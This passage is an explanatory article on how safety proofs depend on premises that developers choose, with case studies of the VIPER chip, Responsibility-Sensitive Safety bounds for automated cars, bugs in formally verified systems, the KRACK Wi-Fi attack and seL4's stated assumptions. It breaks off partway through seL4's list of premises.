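# Regulating safety proofs whose key premises are chosen by the developer

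## What a safety proof assumes and who chooses the premises

A safety proof is a mathematical or machine-checked argument that a system meets a stated safety property if certain premises hold. The proof takes these premises as given. Engineers have produced such proofs for microprocessors, operating-system kernels and aircraft software, and some researchers want them for artificial intelligence. Proofs are attractive because a chip or a program can enter far more states than anyone could test, and a proof can cover every state that its premises allow. It doesn't cover any other states, and the company seeking approval usually writes the premises.

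### The conditional form

Every safety proof has the same logical shape: if premises A hold, then system S has property G.

Take a lift whose machinery can safely carry 630 kilograms. If no passenger weighs more than 75 kilograms, then eight passengers weigh at most 8 × 75 = 600 kilograms, and eight people can ride safely. The arithmetic is flawless, and it stays flawless when eight rugby players of 100 kilograms each step in. Premise A is then false, and the proof no longer gives any reason to think the lift is safe. Nor does a false premise show that the lift is unsafe, since one heavy passenger might be riding with seven children. It only removes the support for the conclusion. (Premises that contradict one another are worse, because in standard logic anything at all follows from them.)

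Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, wrote that a theorem about the world is true if its axioms are true, or corresponds to the facts if the mathematical model fits closely enough, and that there is usually no way to prove either condition mathematically. Barwise called confusing a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, similarly describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee, given the premises that users specify.

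Checking the derivation and checking the premises are therefore separate jobs. A computer can check the derivation, using a proof checker that rejects any step that breaks its rules of inference. Checking the premises takes evidence about the world, such as measurements, field records and tests. This evidence never amounts to certainty, and evidence about how computers behave is harder to gather than one might expect. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that an experienced motorist can drive a car briefly and predict how it will cope with a steep hill. A short trial is a poorer guide to a computer, which is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

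### Five kinds of premise

The specification is the exact statement of the property G. It is a premise because anyone who relies on the proof assumes that G is the property they need. If G for the lift is "the cable does not break", a proof of G does not show whether the doors can close on somebody's arm. Song and colleagues separate verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and a proof that a system meets its specification settles only verification.

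An environment model is a mathematical description of the world in which the system is meant to operate. AI researchers call it a world model. The lift proof contains a crude one that treats passengers as stationary weights. According to Barwise, many "bugs" in released software arise because the builders failed to anticipate a situation in which the program would have to run, not because the program itself contains an error.

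A bound is an assumed numerical limit, like the 75 kilograms above. For automated cars, one such bound is the maximum braking of the car in front, which helps determine what following distance counts as safe.

A safety proof also assumes, without proof, that certain hardware and tools work correctly. Paulson notes that programmers assume their machine executes the programming language correctly and usually don't plan for compiler faults or melted components. People who verify a security architecture typically assume that its encryption is unbreakable. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions they have fully verified, still need to test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it leaves out, and the kernel's timing.

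The last kind concerns how people behave. A proof may depend on a driver taking back the wheel within a few seconds, or on a nurse responding to an alarm. Barwise thought human behaviour was the hardest part of the world to model. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires and her physical abilities, such as whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately.

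These kinds of premises overlap. For example, a limit on how hard the car in front will brake is both a number and a claim about what other drivers do.

### Certification and the applicant's incentive

Certification is how an authority decides whether a product is fit to enter service. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, submits a design and evidence, and the regulator judges the evidence against a published standard that sets out what an applicant has to show. Most regulators lack the staff to examine everything themselves, so they delegate part of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorises people inside aircraft companies to make findings on its behalf, and in the European Union independent organisations called notified bodies assess the riskier medical devices.

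Some authorities have explicitly asked for mathematical proof. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology, traces the demand to 1983, when the US Department of Defense issued its "Orange Book" of criteria for secure computers. To reach the highest class, a supplier had to prove that the design conformed to a formal model of security. Critics then attacked the model itself. In 1986 an advisory council to the British Cabinet Office called for mathematical proof wherever a computer failure could kill more than ten people.

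The developer usually sets the premises of a safety proof because it knows the system best. It has the design documents and test records, and it knows the intended use. An outsider writing the premises from scratch would have to ask the developer for most of the facts.

Logicians call a premise weaker when it rules out less. A proof from weaker premises covers more of what can happen, but a system that has to pass under them costs more to build or does less. Suppose the lift's designer had to allow for passengers of 90 kilograms. The same machinery could then carry seven people (7 × 90 = 630), and a lift for eight would need machinery rated for 720 kilograms. The manufacturer gains from the figure of 75, while the passengers bear much of the risk if it is wrong. Even an honest company may choose a favourable premise, because several values may be defensible where data are limited, and the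 company has little reason to keep looking once it finds one under which the proof succeeds. Liability and reputation give it a reason to be more cautious, but they mostly take effect after an accident, and only if investigators trace the accident to the premise.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof that a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In real projects, when a program fails during design, somebody changes the program with the specification in view or changes the specification in light of the failure, so the two are no longer independent. The paper discusses specifications, but its reasoning also applies to bounds and environment models. If a developer picks a bound after seeing which values let the proof go through, the success of the proof is weak evidence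 of safety.

### Whether programs can be verified at all

That point about independence was part of a broader attack on program verification. De Millo and colleagues, three American computer scientists, argued that a proof does little by itself to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Belief comes from a social process in which colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Errors can still survive this process. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues wrote that program verifications are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so no such process can start and verification "is bound to fail".

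They also argued that, even on the verifiers' own terms, no proof can cover every step from requirement to program. The requirement begins as an informal wish and the program is a formal object, so some step between them must be informal. They feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers convinced that a system cannot fail remove its redundancy. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

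The paper drew sharp replies. One critic, whom MacKenzie quotes, did not believe that the correctness of a theorem "is to be decided by a general election". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting later on his own published reply, *Letter to the Editor*, said the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. De Millo and colleagues' main prediction was that verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work would be basically impossible, but seL4 is such a system and has been verified. Proof checkers can now check proofs that no human would read, but they cannot check the informal step of turning what people want into a specification.

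Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) argued that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which act as causes inside physical machines. It concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". The paper drew angry letters. Three verification researchers answered that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter, and that denying any useful link between them would make physical science impossible too. Barwise, reviewing the dispute, agreed with Fetzer about the gap but rejected the pessimism, arguing that a proof about a computer is as trustworthy as any other piece of applied mathematics whose model has similar evidence behind it. Paulson held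 that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

Fetzer was right that logic alone can never establish A in the conditional when A concerns a physical machine. There can still be good evidence for A, but how much there is, and whether anybody outside the company has seen it, varies from case to case.

### The VIPER dispute

The question became a commercial one while the philosophers were still arguing, because of a British microprocessor called VIPER. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER for uses in which a computer error could kill. Its team, led by John Cullyer, planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions of the chip, from the most abstract to the most detailed. The first specified what each instruction should do. The second modelled the steps in executing an instruction,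 the third was a "block model" of the main components, and the fourth was the layout of logic gates from which manufacturers make chips. In a paper written at the end of 1986, the team said it had used formal methods to satisfy certification authorities that the gate-level design conformed to the specification. According to MacKenzie, the same paper made clear that part of the chain was still unfinished.

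Charter Technologies, a small English firm, bought licences to VIPER technology and actively marketed it anyway. A 1988 advertisement offered a microprocessor with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification.

Meanwhile, Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge was doing the machine-checked part. Linking the top two levels took six person-months and more than a million steps of inference. A second proof, from the specification down to the block model, was still incomplete when Cohn stopped after more than seven million steps. Cohn (1989) explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the results held only if nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction and its time-out for unresponsive memory never came into play. Cohn thought such premises perfectly natural, but warned that readers can easily overlook them in advertising, even though the formal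 theorem states them in its "if" part.

The designers of VIPER, a safety chip, built it to halt when memory failed to respond, but the proofs covered only runs in which memory always responded. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for the US space agency NASA, Brock and Hunt (1991) found that the top-level specification left out several safety-critical behaviours of this sort. The laboratory knew of the gaps, but closing them would have required a radically different kind of specification.

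Cohn's experience also shows how much an outsider depends on the developer. Cohn received part of the block model as a diagram and had to guess some of the connections from matching names. The first formal version swapped two lines by mistake, but its results looked plausible until a chance inspection revealed the error. The gate-level designs were proprietary and not public.

Brock and Hunt assessed the derivation as well as the premises. The link from the block model to the gates rested on simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns, and nobody had proved that the patterns covered every case. They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Their employer had an interest in that conclusion because it was developing a proven microprocessor of its own, but Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

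VIPER sold badly, partly because it was slow and simple. In January 1991 Charter took the Ministry of Defence to the High Court. One of its allegations was that calling VIPER proved had misrepresented the chip. The ministry contested the allegations, but Charter went into liquidation before any hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Nobody had found a design fault in the chips. Martyn Thomas, head of a British software company, later defended the claim of proof, arguing that most of mathematics would be "unproven and unprovable" by the strict standard of VIPER's critics.

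The VIPER case thus involved an overstated proof and premises that buyers could easily miss, but not harm from a false premise. The legal dispute was about the derivation, and part of the official response also focused on it. In April 1991 the ministry issued an interim standard for safety-critical software, preferring "Formal Proof", in which every formula follows from earlier ones or from axioms, to the looser "Rigorous Argument" of scientific papers. A developer could fully meet that definition of proof while choosing its own premises.

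## How a chosen number decides whether a car is proved safe

The premises in the VIPER proofs were yes-or-no conditions, such as memory always responding. In automated driving, some of the most important premises are numbers, and a developer who picks a different number gets a different answer from the same proof. The best-known case is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017.

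Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that test driving can't show that an automated car is safe enough. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Checking that figure on the road would take roughly thirty billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after every software change. They didn't expect simulators to solve the problem either, because a simulator may reproduce how people react to one way of driving but not to another, so validating it is as hard as validating the car.

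They therefore wanted a proof, but no proof can show that a car will never be in a collision. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS is instead meant to prove that the automated car will never *cause* an accident, with "cause" defined mathematically. Its rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where a pedestrian might be hidden. The rule for following distance is the simplest.

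### Deriving the following distance

One car follows another along a straight road. The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The proof also needs four bounds:

- ρ, the response time, is the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car accelerates during that delay.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car applies afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car applies.

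In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is speeding up. During its response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v stops after v²/(2b), so the rear car needs a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car, meanwhile, travels v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car stays behind if the starting gap plus the front car's stopping distance is at least the rear car's total. The smallest safe gap is therefore

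d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only where the cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justified this by noting that once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Two plausible sets of values give very different gaps:

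| | Cautious values | Assertive values |
|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Rear car's acceleration a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Rear car's weakest braking b_min | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's hardest braking b_max | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Rear car's distance to stop | 167.6 m | 95.3 m |
| Front car's distance to stop | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Smallest safe gap d | about 111 m | about 39 m |

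In the same traffic, a car 50 metres behind another is proved safe under the assertive values but not under the cautious ones. Raising b_min alone from 4 to 6 m/s² would shorten the gap required under the cautious values by about 45 metres. The developer can measure how its own car brakes and responds, but b_max is a claim about every vehicle that car might follow.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 45 metres, 11.25 metres less than the proof assumed. The car following at 39 metres still needs 11.25 metres to stop when it reaches the stationary car, so it hits that car at √(2 × 6 × 11.25) ≈ 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. This calculation assumes that the rear car performs as badly as its bounds allow. If it hadn't accelerated during the response time and had then braked at 7 m/s², it would have stopped nearly five metres short of the front car. A false bound can therefore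 go unnoticed for a long time if other premises leave some margin.

### Who caused the crash

Under the RSS definitions, the front driver caused that 42 km/h collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained that b_max is "an upper bound on reasonable behavior" and need not be a physical limit. A driver who brakes harder than b_max in a dangerous situation becomes responsible for any accident. The automated car braked as the rules required, so the theorem that it never causes an accident is still true.

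The number b_max therefore both describes how other people drive and forms part of the specification, because it helps define what counts as causing an accident. A developer who lowers it shortens the gap the car must keep and also shifts blame onto other drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to guard against this by requiring the model to be "sound", meaning that whenever it clears the automated car of responsibility, ordinary human judgement should clearly agree. Most people who watched a car run into the back of another would probably blame the one behind, so a value of 8 m/s² looks unsound if ordinary cars often brake harder. But the proof can't establish whether the value is sound, because that depends on how cars brake and whom people blame.

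### Where the numbers come from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that regulation should set the four bounds to "reasonable values", perhaps with different values for robots and humans and for wet or icy roads. Anyone who wanted to run RSS before regulators did so had to choose values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies a free software library for RSS, gives default braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² and attributes them to a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Intel called its values suggestions and acknowledged that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². It also questioned whether anyone could, or should, stop drivers from braking as hard as their cars can.

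In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Jack Weast, an Intel engineer who also led Mobileye's work on standards, listed the hardest braking of six cars, calculated from their stopping distances. The figures range from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911, so all six exceed 8 m/s². The car following at 39 metres would crash into that Porsche at about 56 km/h. Weast showed the audience this spread and asked what b_max should be.

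*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used an RSS braking rule as a benchmark for a new safety system and set the front car's hardest braking at 4 m/s², less than a third of the Porsche's. Nobody was seeking approval for a car in that study, but the formula can be used with 4 just as it can with 12.

### What happens on real roads

The most thorough examination of the bounds is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by Koopman, Osyk and Weast, who were sympathetic to RSS and set out to validate and improve it. Intel funded the work and would have preferred that they find no problems, which makes their criticisms more persuasive.

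Koopman and colleagues first considered friction, which limits how hard a car can brake and depends on both the tyre and the road. The coefficient of friction is the ratio of the greatest grip to the force pressing the car onto the road. It can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof can't cap the front car's braking without restricting the tyres that people fit. New brakes, underinflated tyres or a driver with strong legs can also make the front car brake harder. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but Koopman and colleagues doubted that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads.

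The rear car's braking can fall below b_min just as easily. Brakes fade when they overheat, and they work less well after a splash from a puddle. On a downhill slope the car presses less firmly on the road while gravity pulls it forward. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. The two cars may not even be on the same surface, because the front car might brake on a cleared wheel track in the snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. Koopman and colleagues also listed events that break the premises outright, such as a boulder that stops the front car dead, or a lorry that spills slime eels across the road. (The eels were a real incident.)

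They also found collisions that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s², the most it can manage. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car gains on the front car until its harder braking brings the two speeds level, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. With no gap, the cars would collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

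The cause was that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed midway through their proof that b_min is smaller than b_max, but didn't include that condition in their theorem. Comparing the resting positions is enough only under that condition. Elsewhere, they suggested a larger b_min for robotic cars because such cars can brake better than human drivers. A proof checker would have rejected the unstated assumption. Koopman and colleagues found the problem by modelling the motion, and they added terms to the formula for when the rear car has the better brakes.

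Repairing the algebra was easier than dealing with the bounds. One option is to replace each bound with a probability distribution and calculate the chance of a crash. Koopman and colleagues rejected this because it would give up much of the benefit of having a proof. They also rejected the opposite approach, in which a developer picks a "worst" value that is only probably true and treats it as certain, because that "simply buries the problem". If one car in a thousand can brake harder than b_max, the chance of meeting one remains even though the theorem no longer includes it.

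### Splitting the road into small regions

Bounds that covered every case would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated that at 25 m/s, a car on ice needs a gap of more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. Other drivers wouldn't tolerate a car that kept that gap on a dry summer's day.

An automated vehicle is meant to drive in a set of conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain. Their solution was to divide this domain into many small regions, which they called micro-operational design domains, each with its own strict bounds. One region might be flat, dry motorway and another steep, icy road. For each region, the developer proves that a following distance is safe in the worst case the region's bounds allow, and can check that case with a physical test. The car switches between regions as conditions change.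 A further region covers situations outside the planned domain, where the car tries to stop safely.

The uncertainty is then confined to the car's judgement of which region it is in. Koopman and colleagues suggested basing that judgement on prior evidence as well as direct observation. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather should switch to the icy region before its sensors detect any ice, and a car that sees a ball roll into the street should slow down as if a child were about to follow.

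This improves on a single global bound because the developer can be strict about ice without making the car keep an icy-road gap in July. But the developer still has to draw the boundaries and decide how much evidence of ice is enough, and each proof now depends on the premise that the car has recognised its region correctly. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work. The car also can't detect every difference that matters. It may detect rain fairly well, but it usually can't tell whether the car ahead has new tyres.

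### Caution against traffic flow

The pressure to choose favourable values comes partly from other road users. If every car is five metres long and travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one lane carries about 2,450 cars an hour with gaps of 39 metres and about 930 with gaps of 111 metres. Intel warned that a large difference between b_min and b_max produces very defensive driving and keeps the car out of dense traffic. It also described the German custom of leaving a gap in metres equal to half one's speed in km/h, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. The cautious values in the table require about twice that gap, while the assertive ones allow a smaller one.

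*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), an account of RSS in practice, describes the bounds as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Weast made a similar case to the US road safety regulator in Nextgov's *Autonomous Vehicle Standards Don't Have to Reinvent the Wheel* (2021), arguing that cars should prepare for what is reasonably foreseeable, "not a theoretical worst-case". This is a fair point, since human drivers couldn't drive without relying on such expectations. But it makes b_max a decision about acceptable risk, which a passenger may not realize when told that the car is "proved" safe.

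One way to choose the bounds is to fit them to recordings of human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) does this by numerical optimisation on data from Los Angeles, without needing many collision records. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM), whose members include Mobileye, describes a project to find representative values in existing US driving data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how nearby vehicles will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from driving data instead of using fixed ones. It uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways.

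The largest set of numbers comes from Shanghai. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 6,146 recorded episodes of one car following another on freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They called the original RSS distance overly conservative, but in simulation RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with the human driver.

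Hassanin and colleagues then shortened the distance by replacing the maximum acceleration with the rear car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and they added a gap for cars at a standstill. Average speeds rose and gaps shrank. They measured safety by time to collision, the time before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In most of the near-crashes, the average lowest time to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one driving controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with another.

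These good results came partly from replacing one premise with a more convenient one. The original proof allows the car to accelerate at any rate up to a during its response time, while the modified version assumes the car won't accelerate harder than it did just before. Intel had considered and rejected a similar shortcut, in which a car keeps a shorter gap when it doesn't intend to accelerate. The software would also have to know about every unintended acceleration, such as the speed a car gains going downhill.

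A more basic problem with fitting the bounds to data is that most recordings show ordinary driving, whereas b_max has to hold for the hardest braking the car will ever meet. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adjusting such values while the car is driving, summarises three earlier calibration studies as showing that values matched to average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too slow in normal ones. A regulator can learn from data how often drivers exceed a given bound, but not what rate is acceptable.

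### A standard without values

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, took up the problem, using RSS as its starting point. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, Weast was to lead the working group. The group's standard, IEEE 2846-2022, appeared in April 2022 and deals specifically with "assumptions" about other road users.

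IEEE's (2022) overview of the standard describes common driving situations and lists, for each one, the behaviours of other road users that a developer's safety model must bound. When a car is following another vehicle, the only required bound is on the front vehicle's maximum braking. When a pedestrian is crossing the road, the list includes the pedestrian's speed and response time. The overview gives each limit as a symbol, without a value.

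Any value has to be "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A Porsche can brake at 12.57 m/s², and somebody could measure how often that happens, so on a strict reading a b_max of 8 would fail. A developer could reply that such braking is too rare to be credible, and the definition doesn't specify a rate that an assessor could cite in response.

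The working group published a review of 30 technical documents to help developers find values, and the reported values vary widely. For pedestrians, they include an average speed of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk and a high of 12.4 m/s, roughly an Olympic sprinter's top speed, for someone running across an intersection. The review also cites two regulatory precedents, a UN rule for lane-keeping systems and a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Braking at that rate wrecked the car in the worked example, and three of Weast's six cars can brake harder.

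Besides leaving out the values, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the scope statement on IEEE's *WG* page for the working group. A car could therefore satisfy every bound on pedestrian behaviour and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

In April 2025, IEEE published a companion to the standard, IEEE 3321, which covers ways to validate the bounds and identify values for them. In its May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that adds driving situations and types of road user. The amendment's published scope still concerns which behaviours developers must consider, and complying with either document does not guarantee that a car is safe.

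RSS's proponents have not been entirely consistent about who should set the numbers. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* envisaged discussions among industry and standards bodies, "likely facilitated by regulators". In the IEEE SA interview *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast left the decision to regulators, comparing the bounds to speed limits, which authorities also choose to represent an acceptable risk. As of May 2026, the working group's eight voting members were all companies, including the robotaxi developers Waymo and Zoox. Regulators attended occasionally as observers.

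## Where formally verified software has failed

Researchers have tested several formally verified programs and found almost no faults in the parts that the proofs covered, but quite a lot just outside them. Any premise about how hard other cars brake is shaky, because nobody controls that. Premises about software look easier to check, because the developer can inspect the compiler, the operating system and the network code that the proof assumes are correct.

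### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives when one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies in step are hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system during test runs, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs.

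| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool that passed every program if the prover crashed |
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server that erased its old snapshot before saving the new one |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang. Two of Chapar's bugs arose because its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old, and a lost packet could permanently hide an update from some clients. The developers correctly replied that their guarantee holds if the stated communication properties hold, but they had chosen both the premise of a reliable network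 and a protocol that does not provide one.

Another crash occurred in code that a proof assistant generated from Verdi's proved source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed its missing entries ran out of memory and crashed the lead server. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did discard duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. If such a program handled payments, it could charge a customer twice. The developers had known about the omission but didn't regard it as a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this property. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

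The worst tool bug also affected IronFleet. Its build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The build tool then accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The crash happened in practice because the developers had packaged a 64-bit version of the prover with 32-bit libraries.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They attributed the difference to redundancy, since a proved component can violate its specification only if the developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or verifier that hides it. The linking code has no such protection, but it is usually only a few hundred lines long, and a set of tests aimed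 mainly at these edges of the proof detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A verified compiler among ordinary ones

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a closer comparison because many of them do the same job. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two compilers' outputs matched and a third's differed, the third was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

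One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. A compiler usually has a front end that reads the source code, a middle end that optimises it and a back end that produces instructions for a particular processor. In GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 of the 79 reported bugs were in the middle end, as were 75 of the 202 in LLVM, another compiler. Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs in CompCert.

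Researchers found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end that made the compiler produce wrong code. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated the comparison as false.

Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One kind of instruction has only 16 bits for a number, and the model left out that limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject anything larger. That premise was true, and the assembler reported a visible error where there could have been silent corruption.

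Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. They had tuned their random test programs to stress the middle end, which makes the lack of errors found there more impressive. But the programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the tests provide no evidence about how CompCert handled those.

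Both studies suggest that proof removes most faults within its scope and does not affect those outside it. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 90 of them in code that a proof can cover. A successful proof removes those 90. The other ten are in what the proof assumes, and they now account for all the remaining risk.

A regulator can't estimate from either study how often verified software fails. Fonseca and colleagues examined three prototypes, and the number of bugs they found depended on where they looked and for how long. They declined to compare their total with the total for the unverified systems, which were larger and had far more users. Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, so their counts for different compilers aren't comparable either. Estimating a failure rate would require data such as hours of operation across many verified products, which neither team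 collected.

### The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi

Counting known failures also misses false premises that nobody has noticed. Researchers had proved that the standard method of joining a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, and it had been used for 14 years without a known weakness. In 2017 the security researcher Mathy Vanhoef showed how to break it with a key reinstallation attack (KRACK).

When a laptop joins a home network, it and the access point (usually the router) already share a secret derived from the Wi-Fi password. They then exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

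1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop picks its own random number, combines both numbers with the shared secret to compute a session key, and sends its number back.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends the laptop a second key, for broadcast traffic.
4. The laptop confirms receipt, installs the session key and starts to encrypt its data.

The laptop encrypts each packet using the session key and a counter called a nonce, which goes up by one with every packet. It uses them to generate a stream of bits, k, which it combines with the message m to give the encrypted packet c = m ⊕ k. (Each bit of m ⊕ k is 1 if the corresponding bits of m and k differ, and 0 otherwise.) If the laptop uses the same key and nonce twice, k is the same both times, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. Anyone who records both packets and can guess the first message can then work out the second.

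In 2005, Changhua He and four colleagues proved that the WPA2 handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms the identities of both sides. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green called this "good, important work" and noted that other proofs show the encryption is highly secure as long as nonces never repeat.

As Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explained, the proofs did not model when the laptop installs the key. The original Wi-Fi security standard was also vague on this point, because it described how to process certain handshake messages but not when. Installing a key resets the nonce to its starting value, so the attacker only has to make the laptop install the same key twice:

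1. The attacker sets up a copy of the access point on another radio channel and relays messages between the laptop and the real one. The copy needs the same hardware address, because the session key depends on it.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The laptop has sent it, so it installs the key and begins sending encrypted data.
3. The real access point hasn't received a confirmation, so it sends the third message again.
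4. The attacker passes this on. The laptop installs the same key again and resets the nonce.
5. The laptop's next packets reuse nonces from its earlier ones.

The attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake, so everything that He and colleagues proved remains true. But the attacker can decrypt packets and, with some of Wi-Fi's encryption methods, forge them. The attack was even worse against some versions of Linux and Android, which installed a key consisting entirely of zeros. Windows and Apple's iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message, which protected them from this form of the attack, but a related attack on the broadcast key still worked against them.

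The security proof for WPA2's encryption relied on the premise that nonces never repeat under the same key. The handshake was supposed to ensure this, but its own proof did not establish it, and nobody had combined the two proofs to check. Vanhoef pointed out that a device could reinstall a key, and so reuse nonces, even without an attacker, whenever radio interference destroyed the handshake's fourth message. Some devices may therefore have been violating the premise in ordinary use for years.

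### The premises that seL4 publishes

The missing key installation was hard to spot because nobody had listed it as something the proof left out. The developers of seL4 try to avoid this problem. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a flaw in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out seven premises in fairly plain language:

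- **Assembly code.** The kernel's hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines for ARM processors, is correct.
- **Hardware.** The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions and is free of tampering.
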